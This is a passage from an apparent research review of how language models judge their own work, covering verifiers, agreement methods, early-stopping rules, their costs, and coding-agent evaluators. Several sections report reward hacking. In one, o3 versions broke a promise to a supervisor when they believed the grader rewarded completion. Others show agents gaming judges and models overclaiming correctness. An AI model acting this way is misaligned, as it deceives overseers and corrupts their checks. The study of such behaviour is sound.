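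Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The average partial correlation rose by about 0.35, and 22 of the 33 values passed 0.5. Some increase is almost automatic, because a judge that only checks whether two answers match will usually judge well when its reference is right and badly when it is wrong. Its solving and judging scores therefore become more closely linked even if its overall judging doesn't improve.

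On MMLU-Pro, having a reference answer improved judging for models that could answer more than about half of the questions themselves. It made weaker models worse at judging, because a wrong reference can lead a judge to reject a correct answer. The 50% threshold is specific to that dataset.

This is evidence against showing a judge only the work it has to assess. A judge may do better if it solves the problem first and can refer to its own solution. The weakness of this method for self-checking is that if the model makes the same mistake twice, the two answers will match even though both are wrong.

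### Agreement can beat a separate reader

Comparing separate attempts at a problem can sometimes replace a judge. In *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thought Representations for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Yue, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 answered each question several times. If its answers agreed often enough, the system kept the most common one. Otherwise, it sent the question to GPT-4, whose output tokens cost 30 times as much.

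On GSM8K, the best agreement-based system was 95.1% accurate, compared with 95.8% for GPT-4 and at most 89.2% for systems that used a text-based verifier instead. The systems with verifiers were also less accurate at the same cost. Across six reasoning datasets, the best group of agreement methods was about 92.9% accurate, compared with 93.1% for GPT-4, at 40% of GPT-4's cost.

Yue and colleagues call all four verifiers "external", but two of them were GPT-3.5 in a new prompt. One judged only the question, and the other also saw GPT-3.5's most common answer. The other two verifiers were small language models fine-tuned for the same decisions. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how a strong, unrelated judge would compare. It does show that asking a weak model to judge in a new prompt was less useful here than having it solve the problem repeatedly.

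Agreement between two attempts at a problem is weaker evidence that the answer is right when the attempts share mistakes. Suppose each attempt is right 80% of the time and they fail independently. Out of 100 problems, both are right on 64 and both are wrong on four. If two of those four produce matching wrong answers, the answers that agree are right 97% of the time. If the attempts instead share many of their mistakes, they might both be right on 75 problems and both wrong on 15, with matching wrong answers on 12. The answers that agree are then right only 86% of the time.

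Yue and colleagues found that changing the examples in the prompt often wasn't enough to prevent such repeated mistakes. Instead, they asked GPT-3.5 to write some solutions in ordinary language and others as short programs. The two forms tended to fail in different ways, so agreement between them was better evidence that an answer was correct. One model can therefore provide some of the variety that people usually seek from different models, although both forms still depend on the same model's knowledge.

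Sharing answers between solvers can also undo the benefit of separate attempts. In one experiment, when GPT-3.5's two answers disagreed, GPT-4 received both as hints. This helped slightly on date questions but greatly reduced accuracy on GSM8K and a test of causal reasoning. A second solver is more useful as a check if it finishes its own attempt before receiving the first one's answer.

### Judging research proposals

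Many open-ended questions cannot be checked with a simple test or by seeing whether several attempts reach the same final answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined one example, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field rated them.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Another experienced researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none was clearly better than chance. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the ranking of the models is very uncertain.

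The judges had to recognise which of two proposals contained the better idea, and using a different model from the one that wrote them can't solve that problem. Both proposals in a pair came from the same model, so a general preference for its style would help them equally. Even changing the order of the proposals could move the judges' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

The models also paid too much attention to whether a proposal answered the question that had inspired it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs inspired by different questions. Given its overall score, that implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs inspired by the same question. Removing the question from the prompt improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

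With more reasoning, Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. General ability was a poor predictor of success, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

The human labels are uncertain too. Before discussion, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 68% by letting pairs of researchers discuss their disagreements and then keeping only judgements made with strong confidence. They reached 77% by also requiring a clear difference in scores and limiting how often any proposal appeared. *TASTE* therefore covers the cases where experts' preferences were clearest, and it measures agreement with those preferences, not whether the research would succeed.

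The researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, before their discussions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time, or a chance to search the literature, might change both the labels and the models' scores.

Models do much better when they can learn from the results of their choices. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them choose a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Over eight tasks, the best human attempt needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 did to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments is a different task from choosing between proposals, but the feedback probably helps, because a model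 that pursues a poor idea in *TasteVal* can see the result and change course, while a judge in *TASTE* has only the text.

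## Training a model to judge its own work

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, models with no special training in judging gained little from checking their own answers. Training can improve self-judgement considerably, at least in mathematics, so those results don't reflect a fixed limit. The most impressive example is DeepSeekMath-V2, which researchers trained with a verifier to assess its own proofs. Afterwards, the model could both write proofs and assess them. However, a model trained to satisfy a judge may learn what the judge accepts instead of what is correct.

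### Practice at solving and practice at judging

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems in two ways. One version of each model earned rewards for correct solutions. The other also wrote solutions, but earned rewards only for correctly judging whether its solutions were right. Half of the solutions it judged were wrong, so it couldn't do well by accepting them all. The table shows how accurately the models then judged solutions by a DeepSeek model.

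| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Practice at judging helped models of every size. Chen and colleagues conclude that practice at solving doesn't produce a similar improvement, but in this test their conclusion held only for the two smaller models.

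Training to judge also shortened the models' reasoning. Across six benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter judge solved 38.4% of problems using 1,152 tokens each, while the version trained to solve problems reached 38.9% using 4,458. On AIME 2025, however, the judge scored only 11.7%, compared with 18.1% for the other version. Chen and colleagues think the judge uses less text on pointless checks, and it did recover more often from mistakes planted in partial solutions. It may also have learned to write less because judging an answer usually takes less text than finding one.

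### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade proofs

A program can check a numerical answer against a known one, but it can't check a proof written in ordinary language. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model to verify such proofs.

They collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, one with minor errors or missing details scored 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw scored 0. The verifier read a problem and a proof, described any flaws and gave its own score, *s*′. If its output had the right format, it earned

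*R*ₛ = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|,

where *s* is the mathematicians' score.

This reward had a loophole. A verifier could give a bad proof the correct score of 0 because of a flaw it had made up, and still earn the full reward. To close the loophole, experts also scored the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers used those scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier. It checks whether the flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then became the product of three terms:

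*R*ᵥ = *R*(format) × *R*ₛ × *R*(meta),

where *R*(meta) is the meta-verifier's score for the criticism. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier made that quality measurement itself, though, and the verifier had trained to please it, so ratings from experts would have been stronger evidence.

### Rewarding an honest assessment

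Next, the researchers trained a proof generator, using the verifier's score as the reward. When they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in a single pass, it tended to claim the proof was correct even when the dedicated verifier easily found flaws. But it could improve the proof when given the verifier's criticisms.

Shao and colleagues give no figures for this observation. It also doesn't show that judging in the same context was the problem, because the verifier had been trained specifically to find flaws, while the generator had so far earned rewards only for its proofs. A cleaner test would have the same generator judge the same proof in a new prompt.

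They responded by rewarding the generator for its assessment as well:

*R* = *R*(format) × (0.76*R*ᵧ + 0.24*R*₂),

*R*₂ = (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *R*(meta).

*s* is the verifier's score for the proof, equal to *R*ᵧ, and *s*′ is the score the generator gives itself. *R*(meta) measures the quality of the generator's written assessment. If the format is correct and the meta-verification score is 1, the rewards are as follows.

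| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator receives a reward of 0.24 if it admits a fatal flaw in its proof and nothing if it hides the flaw, but a correct proof receives far more. It therefore does best by finding and fixing flaws before it finishes.

The formula doesn't reward calibrated probabilities. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of being perfect and is otherwise fatally flawed. Ignoring the meta-verifier, the average accuracy reward is 0.6 for a self-score of 1, 0.5 for a self-score of 0.5, and 0.4 for a self-score of 0. The generator therefore gains most by giving itself full marks whenever it is more than 50% sure the proof is perfect, a threshold too low for a stopping rule that needs 95% confidence.

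### What the trained model could do alone

The generator's self-assessment then served as a stopping rule. If the generator found flaws that it couldn't fix within its limit of 128,000 tokens, the software gave it back its proof and assessment for another attempt. This continued until the generator gave its own proof full marks or had made eight attempts.

Shao and colleagues ran this process 32 times on each of 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). More attempts produced better proofs, and the proofs the model rated highest were much better than average. So in-place self-judgement had become useful after training. But the final verifier graded these proofs, so errors that both it and the generator miss wouldn't show up in the results.

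Human experts graded the competition entries. The model solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on Putnam 2024, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These entries came from a much larger search, which started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 checks of each proof. The model then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, up to a limit of 16 rounds.

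The final generator wrote and checked all the proofs in this search, so it no longer needed another model as its judge. But it judged each proof in many separate runs, so the competition results mainly support having a model judge its own work in a separate context. The generator and verifier weren't fully separate during training, because the generator started each round from the verifier's weights. Training with a separate verifier can evidently reduce the need for a separate judge later, though Shao and colleagues don't measure how closely the generator's single-pass assessments came to match the verifier's.

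### Training both skills in one pass

When problems have known answers, a model can learn to judge itself without a language model as its teacher. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to write a solution and a verdict on it in a single pass. A program compared both with the known answer and assigned these rewards:

| | Model accepts its answer | Model rejects its answer |
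|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 0.25 |

They report better solutions and verdicts than methods that train the two skills separately, in 51–71% of the training time. Judging in the same pass therefore does not inevitably lead to the overclaiming seen in early versions of DeepSeekMath-V2.

However, this reward itself encourages some overclaiming. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, accepting it earns *p* on average, while rejecting it earns 0.5*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*). Accepting therefore earns a higher average reward whenever *p* is above one third. A model that maximizes this reward would accept many answers it thinks are probably wrong. Engineers who want to use the verdict as a stopping rule would need a different reward, or a score to which they can apply a stricter cutoff.

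Chen and colleagues got their best results by alternating between periods of solving and periods of judging during training. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.3% this way, compared with 37.2% when every training step mixed the two. They didn't have the model produce a solution and a judgment in one pass, and the two studies used different training problems, so it remains unclear which approach works better.

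### Teaching a model where to stop

DeepSeekMath-V2 and FABSVer judge complete solutions. *ESTAR* instead trains a model to propose stopping points within its reasoning and uses a separate classifier to check them. Training has three stages.

1. The researchers train the classifier, a set of small decision trees, to predict whether stopping now would give the same answer as full reasoning. It reads the model's token probabilities, including how strongly the model favours one answer, how often the favourite has changed and whether confidence is still rising.
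2. They divide recorded traces into sentences and request an answer after each one. Where it matches the final answer, they insert a stop token, with at most five in a trace. They then fine-tune the model on these traces so that it learns to write the token. For traces that ended in a wrong answer, they first add a hint with the right one and let the model finish.
3. In reinforcement learning, the software requests an answer wherever the model proposes to stop and cuts the trace at the first proposal that gives a correct answer. Correctness counts for half of the reward, an early stop for a quarter and proper format for a quarter.

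In use, the correct answer is unknown, so the trace ends only if the model proposes a stop and the classifier gives it a score of at least 0.9.

In the main result, token use falls from 4,799 to 1,290 and accuracy from 74.9% to 74.2%. Averages over the same two medical and two mathematics question sets show that the 4,799 figure is not for the original Qwen3-8B model.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens |
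|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.7% | 3,727 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, no early exit | 74.9% | 4,799 |
| Original model with the classifier | 73.3% | 1,508 |
| Full system | 74.2% | 1,290 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning had made the reasoning longer, particularly on AIME, where the average rose from 6,123 to 9,871 tokens with no gain in accuracy. The full system used 73% fewer tokens than the model trained this way and 65% fewer than the original model. The classifier alone had already cut token use by 60%.

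The extra reduction in tokens from training the model comes entirely from MATH-500, where length fell from 2,019 tokens with the classifier alone to 635 with the full system. On the other three benchmarks combined, the full system used more tokens than the classifier alone. The fine-tuning data came from MATH-500, so the model was trained on problems it was later tested on. The full system's higher accuracy comes mostly from solving one more AIME problem out of 30.

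*ESTAR* gives good evidence that a small trained classifier can decide when to stop, but weak evidence that a model can learn to decide for itself. Its main comparison doesn't include the fully trained model stopping on its own proposals without the classifier.

### Learning to please the judge

A model that learns from a judge can earn high rewards by doing the task well or by working out what the judge rewards. The two look the same as long as the judge rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work in training.

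The experiment used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from one run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. One copy of each version was fine-tuned on invented documents claiming that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The second copy's documents claimed the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task.

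| Version of o3 | Broke its promise: grader rewards completion | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest mainly when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. During training, the grader's influence also grew on choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. In an example from a summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

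The habit of guessing what the grader will reward is difficult to train away, because a model that guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that tries to do the task well. Still, the evidence for this habit comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried a small replication on Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect.

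None of these experiments trained a model to assess its own work, but the risk also applies to DeepSeekMath-V2. Shao and colleagues deliberately told the generator what earns a reward by putting the marking scheme in its prompt. The reward for honest self-assessment doesn't remove the risk, because it measures agreement with the verifier. If the generator finds a kind of gap that the verifier always overlooks, it can write a proof with that gap, give itself full marks and earn the maximum reward of 1.

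### Repairing the judge

One reply is that engineers can fix a judge when a model exploits it. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to fill its output with strings of complex code, which led a language-model judge to accept wrong results. Adding a check on style stopped this. Programs used as judges can also have loopholes. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that, while a model was being trained to write formal proofs, its pass rate rose sharply around step 80 because it had found ways to cheat the checking process. Repairing the reward and resuming training from that step largely eliminated the cheating.

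In both cases, the researchers had to notice the problem first. A sudden jump in the pass rate is easy to spot, but a model that gradually learns to write persuasive, slightly flawed proofs would look like it was improving. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) gives a way to predict which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit, so that engineers can screen judges before training begins.

DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier also trained on new proofs as the generator improved. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and further checks tested whether the flaws it reported were real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no check found a genuine flaw, it received a 1. Unclear cases went to human experts or were dropped from the training data. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues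 report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

However, a proof with a flaw that the verifier never recognises would still enter the training data as correct, reinforcing the verifier's tendency to miss such flaws. More training may not fix this. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made judges of proofs better calibrated without improving their mathematical reasoning much. Finding the remaining errors requires a check from outside the training loop, such as the expert grading of DeepSeekMath-V2's competition proofs.

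## What a separate check costs, and how stopping rules are set

A judge outside the original context has to process the reasoning before it can assess it, and a stopping rule may call the judge many times per trace. An in-place check uses much less compute because the model has already processed the text. The judge's extra compute can cancel out the reduction from stopping early, but it is far smaller if the software checks less often, uses a smaller judge or lets the judge reuse its earlier processing. Engineers also have to set the rule's threshold, and statistical tests can now help them keep the loss of correct answers from early stopping below a chosen limit.

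### Why a new prompt means reading again

As a language model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token, called key-value states, and uses them to generate later tokens. In its guide to prompt caching, OpenAI explains that a later request can reuse these states only if the whole prompt up to that point is identical. Each token's state depends on all the tokens before it, so the same paragraph has different states after a different opening. The documentation page *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how vLLM, an open-source engine for running models, enforces this. The engine divides text into blocks and labels each with a code calculated from its own tokens and everything before it, so changing one word near the start changes every later label.

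An in-place question comes after the trace, so the model reuses its stored states and processes only the question. DTSR's separate prompt puts instructions to the judge before the trace, so the stored states don't match and can't be reused, even though the same model is reading the same trace. A different model couldn't use those states with either prompt.

To save computation, engineers could keep the stored states, close the trace and ask for a rating in the next user message. But the models Khullar and colleagues tested distinguished good patches from bad less reliably in a later turn than in a new context, so this arrangement may lose some of the benefit of a separate judge.

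### The cost of reading a 4,000-token trace

Suppose a separate judge checks a 4,000-token trace every 500 tokens. It reads 500 tokens, then 1,000, then 1,500 and so on up to 4,000, for a total of 18,000. For a trace of *T* tokens checked every *d* tokens, the total is

*T*(*T* + *d*) / (2*d*).

The number of tokens a separate judge reads therefore grows roughly with the square of the trace's length. For an 8,000-token trace, it would read 68,000 tokens. If each in-place check uses 80 tokens for the question and score, eight checks add only 640 tokens to the 4,000-token trace.

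Reading a token costs less than writing one, because a model can process the tokens of a finished passage in parallel but has to write new tokens one at a time. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same prices for Anthropic's model. At these rates, writing the 4,000-token trace costs 16 cents. The table shows how much the judge's reading would add if the judge never stopped the trace. It includes the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, at $2 per million tokens read, as an alternative judge.

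| Judge | Check every | Tokens read | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 500 tokens | 18,000 | 14.4 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 | 8.0 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 500 tokens | 18,000 | 3.6 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 | 2.0 cents |

An early stop reduces the cost of both writing and checking. If Astra checks every 500 tokens and stops the trace at 2,000, it has read 5,000 tokens over four checks for 4 cents and saved 8 cents of writing. At 2,500 tokens, the reading costs exactly what the stop saves, and any later stop loses money. With Sol as the judge, a stop at 3,000 tokens still saves money. These figures exclude the question, the instructions and the score, and apply only if the judge can see the raw reasoning.

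A separate judge can also reuse its processing of earlier text. In the prompt that Xiang and colleagues print, the trace comes last, so each new check repeats the previous prompt and adds new text at the end. An engine like vLLM could process each part of the trace once, about 4,000 tokens in total, and take the other 14,000 from its cache. On OpenAI's service, the software would have to send each new stretch as a separately marked block, because reuse works only up to marked points or the ends of messages. Astra's reading would then cost about 5 or 6 cents, including the higher price for storing new text, instead of 14.4 cents.

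### Time, check interval and threshold in DTSR

On MATH-500, Xiang and colleagues found that shortening DTSR's 64-token check interval hardly changed the length of the reasoning but took more time, because the model scored itself more often. Lengthening the interval also took more time, because the model missed good stopping points and wrote more. Accuracy barely changed either way, since the interval affects when the model scores itself but not the score required to stop. Lowering the required score from 100 reduced accuracy, because reasoning stopped before it was complete, and the drop was large at the lowest settings.

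They also measured the average time per problem. The token counts match their results for Qwen3-14B.

| Benchmark | No early exit | DTSR | DEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 3.1 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| AMC 2023 | 8.3 seconds | 6.2 seconds | 15.6 seconds |

DTSR halved the tokens on MATH-500 but cut the time by only 39%. On both benchmarks, it took about 22% more time per token than full reasoning, probably because of the checks. Writing 4,480 tokens in 3.1 seconds would be very fast for a single request to a model of this size, so the reported times are probably the running time of a large batch divided by the number of problems. Such an average reflects computing capacity more than how long one user would wait.

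We can learn little about the two judges from the comparison with DEER, because the two methods were run differently. DTSR used continuous batching, which lets the model generate text for some problems while others are being scored. The DEER implementation waited until generation had finished for every problem before evaluating them together, which left hardware idle. Dong and colleagues point out that other measurements of DEER also conflict. Its developers found that it cut response time by 27.9–40.1%, while Min and colleagues found it slower than full reasoning.

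In their own test, Dong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on vLLM with a rule that requested up to 14 trial answers per question. The average time per generated token stayed within 2% of the full-reasoning figure. Even with the cache off, which made the model reread the trace for every trial answer and every continuation, the average time rose by only 4% on MATH-500 and 2% on MMLU-Pro. Rereading can therefore add a lot to an API bill while adding very little to a self-hosted model's response time. Rereading also seems unlikely to explain why DEER was so slow in Xiang and colleagues' test.

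### A check that reads one token

An even cheaper check avoids writing a score or a trial answer. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, add the end-of-thinking marker to a copy of the unfinished trace, usually followed by "Final answer:", and look at the probabilities for the next token. They calculate the entropy,

EAT = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06.

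Their rule stops the trace when this value becomes steady, which need not mean that it is low. After each paragraph, the software updates a running average *M* and a running variance *V*:

*M* ← (1 − α)*M* + α × EAT

*V* ← (1 − α)*V* + α(EAT − *M*)²

With α at about 0.2, the variance reflects roughly the last five paragraphs. Reasoning stops when *V* falls below a threshold. In the paper's examples, the entropy settled around the point where accuracy stopped improving. This rule is similar to waiting for repeated trial answers to agree and has a similar weakness, because a model's uncertainty can also settle when its answer is wrong.

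On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, EAT used 12–22% fewer tokens than giving every question the same token limit, with no loss of accuracy. It performed about as well as a DEER-style confidence score based on five tokens of a trial answer, with about a fifth of the computation. With 8,000 tokens already in the cache, one check took less than a tenth of a second.

Wang and colleagues also used small models to calculate the entropy for larger ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter model processed the reasoning of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and determined when to stop it, which again saved tokens at the same accuracy. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a local computer did the same for Claude 3.7, which they describe as the only closed model that exposed its full reasoning at the time. This saved at least a minute on each of three AIME problems. Claude's text arrived in chunks of about 100 tokens, and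 the small model could process each chunk before the next arrived, so the checks added no delay.

The small model doesn't have to be able to solve the problem, only to detect when the text it has read points to an answer. This fits the earlier evidence that models have little private information about whether their mathematical answers are correct, but it doesn't show that outside readers are better judges. The entropy is also a designed criterion, not an assessment that the small model gives when asked.

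EAT works poorly on problems the model can't solve, because the entropy often never settles and the trace runs to its limit. For GPQA-Diamond, Wang and colleagues reported results only for questions the model eventually got right most of the time. A deployed system can't select its questions this way, so it would save less computation. The method is also less suitable for code and other long outputs, where the first token reveals little about whether the rest will be right.

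### Stopping when a question has no clear answer

When a question is ambiguous or lacks information, a model may reason for a long time and then guess. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a method that counts phrases such as "cannot determine" and "missing information" as the model writes, and stops the reasoning if they become too frequent. The system can then ask the user for clarification.

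One version models the gaps between these phrases as random draws from a fixed distribution and tests, as the trace grows, whether the gaps have become unusually short. Another version limits the probability of stopping too early on a question that has a clear answer, without making this assumption about the gaps. It limits mistaken stops, but protecting a service's accuracy requires a limit on lost correct answers.

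### Limiting the number of lost answers

Dong and colleagues set such a limit on the share of all questions that full reasoning gets right and the early exit gets wrong. Suppose full reasoning answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a stopping rule gets four of those wrong but two others right. Accuracy falls by two percentage points, but the loss rate is 4%. A limit on losses is therefore stricter than the same limit on the fall in accuracy.

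They choose rules with Learn-then-Test, a general statistical method. It starts from the assumption that a rule is unsafe and requires evidence against that. If the rule loses *k* of *n* calibration questions and the limit is α, the test calculates

*p* = P(at most *k* losses in *n* questions, if the true loss rate is α).

A small *p* means that an unsafe rule would be unlikely to produce so few losses. With a 5% limit and 250 questions, six losses give a *p* of about 3%, and seven give 6.5%. If the test requires *p* to be at most 5%, a rule passes with at most six losses, or 2.4% of the questions. The margin between 2.4% and 5% allows for luck in the choice of questions.

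When many thresholds are tested, an unsafe one may pass by luck. The procedure therefore tests them in a fixed order, from most cautious to most aggressive, and stops at the first failure. It then uses the approved threshold that requires the least compute. If none passes, or none requires less compute than full reasoning, the model finishes its trace.

The method guarantees that, in at least 95% of calibration samples, every approved setting has a true loss rate within the limit. This holds only if later questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. The method doesn't depend on which judge produces the score, so engineers could also use it to set a threshold on a score from a separate prompt.

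### When a learned rule beats a simple one

Dong and colleagues tested stopping rules on 15 combinations of task and model, with a limit of 5% on lost answers. The simplest rule set the same token limit for every question. Other rules stopped the reasoning when one signal passed a threshold, such as the confidence of a trial answer or the number of times it had repeated. Their learned rule, LearnStop, combined eight measurements, including confidence, agreement, length and the frequency of words such as "wait". The table gives the share of tokens each saved in four of the combinations.

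| Task and model | Fixed limit | Single-signal threshold | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 38.5% | 50.6% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 6.1% | 19.2% |

The learned rule saved more than the single-signal thresholds in 13 of the 15 combinations, but more than the fixed limit in only seven. The fixed limit also saved more than the thresholds in 13. If a signal sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer, its threshold must be very strict to stay within 5%, and few traces reach that threshold early.

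This result looks less favourable to confidence than Mo and colleagues' replay, in which a version of DEER passed all the gates. But this test put thresholds at a disadvantage. It split the allowance for error among four signals, while the fixed limit got the whole allowance. The software also checked at fixed lengths, whereas Mo and colleagues found that confidence saved about twice as much at DEER's checkpoints. Even so, many studies compare a stopping rule only with full reasoning, and this result suggests that a plain token limit might have saved as much.

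The fixed limit did well on MMLU-Pro because full reasoning got 18–41% of those questions wrong, depending on the model. Cutting these traces short can't lose a correct answer, and the limit cuts every one that runs past it. GPQA-Diamond also has many questions that full reasoning gets wrong, but some of its correct answers arrive late. For one in ten of the questions that the two Qwen3 models got right, the answer settled only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens. Any limit short enough to save many tokens would lose too many of these correct answers, so only long limits passed the test.

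LearnStop's training target also shows the value of looking ahead. LearnStop learned to predict whether stopping was safe, meaning that either the current answer was right or full reasoning would get the question wrong anyway. When the researchers trained it to predict only whether the current answer was right, it saved 3.6 to 9.7 percentage points less on the mathematics tasks with Qwen3. However, the simpler target did better in three of the other combinations of model and task.

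### Choosing a rule for a particular service

For programs and essays, a sufficiency score is a more practical basis for stopping than a trial answer. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on LiveCodeBench, DTSR cut the length by more than half with a small loss of accuracy. For short answers, returning the trial answer itself prevents the model from resuming its reasoning after a forced stop, a problem that Koh and colleagues found.

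The choice of stopping rule also depends on how much access the designer has to the model. With only the text, the options include a token limit, a separate judge or a small proxy model. Token probabilities allow confidence thresholds and EAT without a second model. Self-hosting also gives access to hidden states, but these aren't always worth using. On MATH-500, a simple probe of Qwen3-8B's hidden states saved 14.1% of the tokens, about the same as a fixed limit and much less than LearnStop.

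If the service charges for rereading, frequent trial answers soon become uneconomical. On mathematics with Qwen3, Dong and colleagues found that LearnStop with 14 checkpoints lost its advantage over a fixed limit once each reread token cost about 3–8% as much as a written one. On Astra or Fable, uncached input costs 20% as much as output. With four checkpoints, the advantage on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B lasted until rereading cost 34% as much as writing. A service that mainly wants to shorten its longest waits may prefer a fixed limit whatever rereading costs. On MMLU-Pro, nine in ten requests finished within 48 seconds with the fixed limit, 63 seconds with LearnStop and 139 seconds with full reasoning.

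The permitted loss depends on how much harm a wrong stop would do, and it can change which stopping rule is best. In eight of the 15 combinations, LearnStop and the fixed limit switched rank at least once as the permitted loss rose from 5% to 20%. If even a few lost answers would be unacceptable, full reasoning may be the only option.

A stopping rule needs at least 59 labelled questions to pass a test at the 5% loss limit, even if it loses none of them, and choosing between two kinds of rule takes at least 72. The questions also have to resemble those the service will receive. When the researchers set rules on one task and used them unchanged on another, both the fixed limit and LearnStop exceeded the 5% loss limit in 18 of 44 cases. A fixed limit chosen for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K lost 22.6% of the questions on MATH-500, and LearnStop lost 21.6%. Recalibrating on the new task brought the average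 loss back below 5% in every case.

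## Separate evaluators in coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results in a loop until it decides that the task is finished. This decision is similar to ending a reasoning trace, but it can come after hours of work. A judge also has more evidence than it would for a reasoning trace, because it can run the software as well as read what the agent wrote.

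Engineers at Anthropic have made a detailed practical case for a separate judge, based on a few demonstrations. Larger studies also find that agents overestimate their own work. They suggest that a separate judge adds little if it only reads the code, and that a reliable test of the result helps more.

### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

In *Harness design for long-running application development*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran describes two ways agents stop too soon. Some models hurry to finish when they think their context window is nearly full. Agents also tend to praise their own work confidently, even when a person can see it is mediocre. The problem is worst in design, where no test can determine whether the work is good.

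Rajasekaran built a harness (the software that surrounds a model and controls its work) with three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification, but leaves out most technical detail because a mistake there would spread through everything built later. A generator builds one feature at a time in stages called sprints and checks its own work at the end of each sprint. An evaluator then uses Playwright, a tool for operating a web browser, to click through the running application as a user would.

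Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on what "done" means. The agreement for one level editor had 27 criteria. After the sprint, the evaluator grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. The sprint fails if any grade falls below its minimum, so an attractive interface can't make up for a broken function. The generator then gets a list of faults to fix.

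The first version of the harness ran on Claude Opus 4.5, so the evaluator was the same model working in a separate context. The evaluator also relied on criteria and thresholds that an engineer had designed, so the system is a poor way to compare self-judgement with external criteria.

### The game maker and the music program

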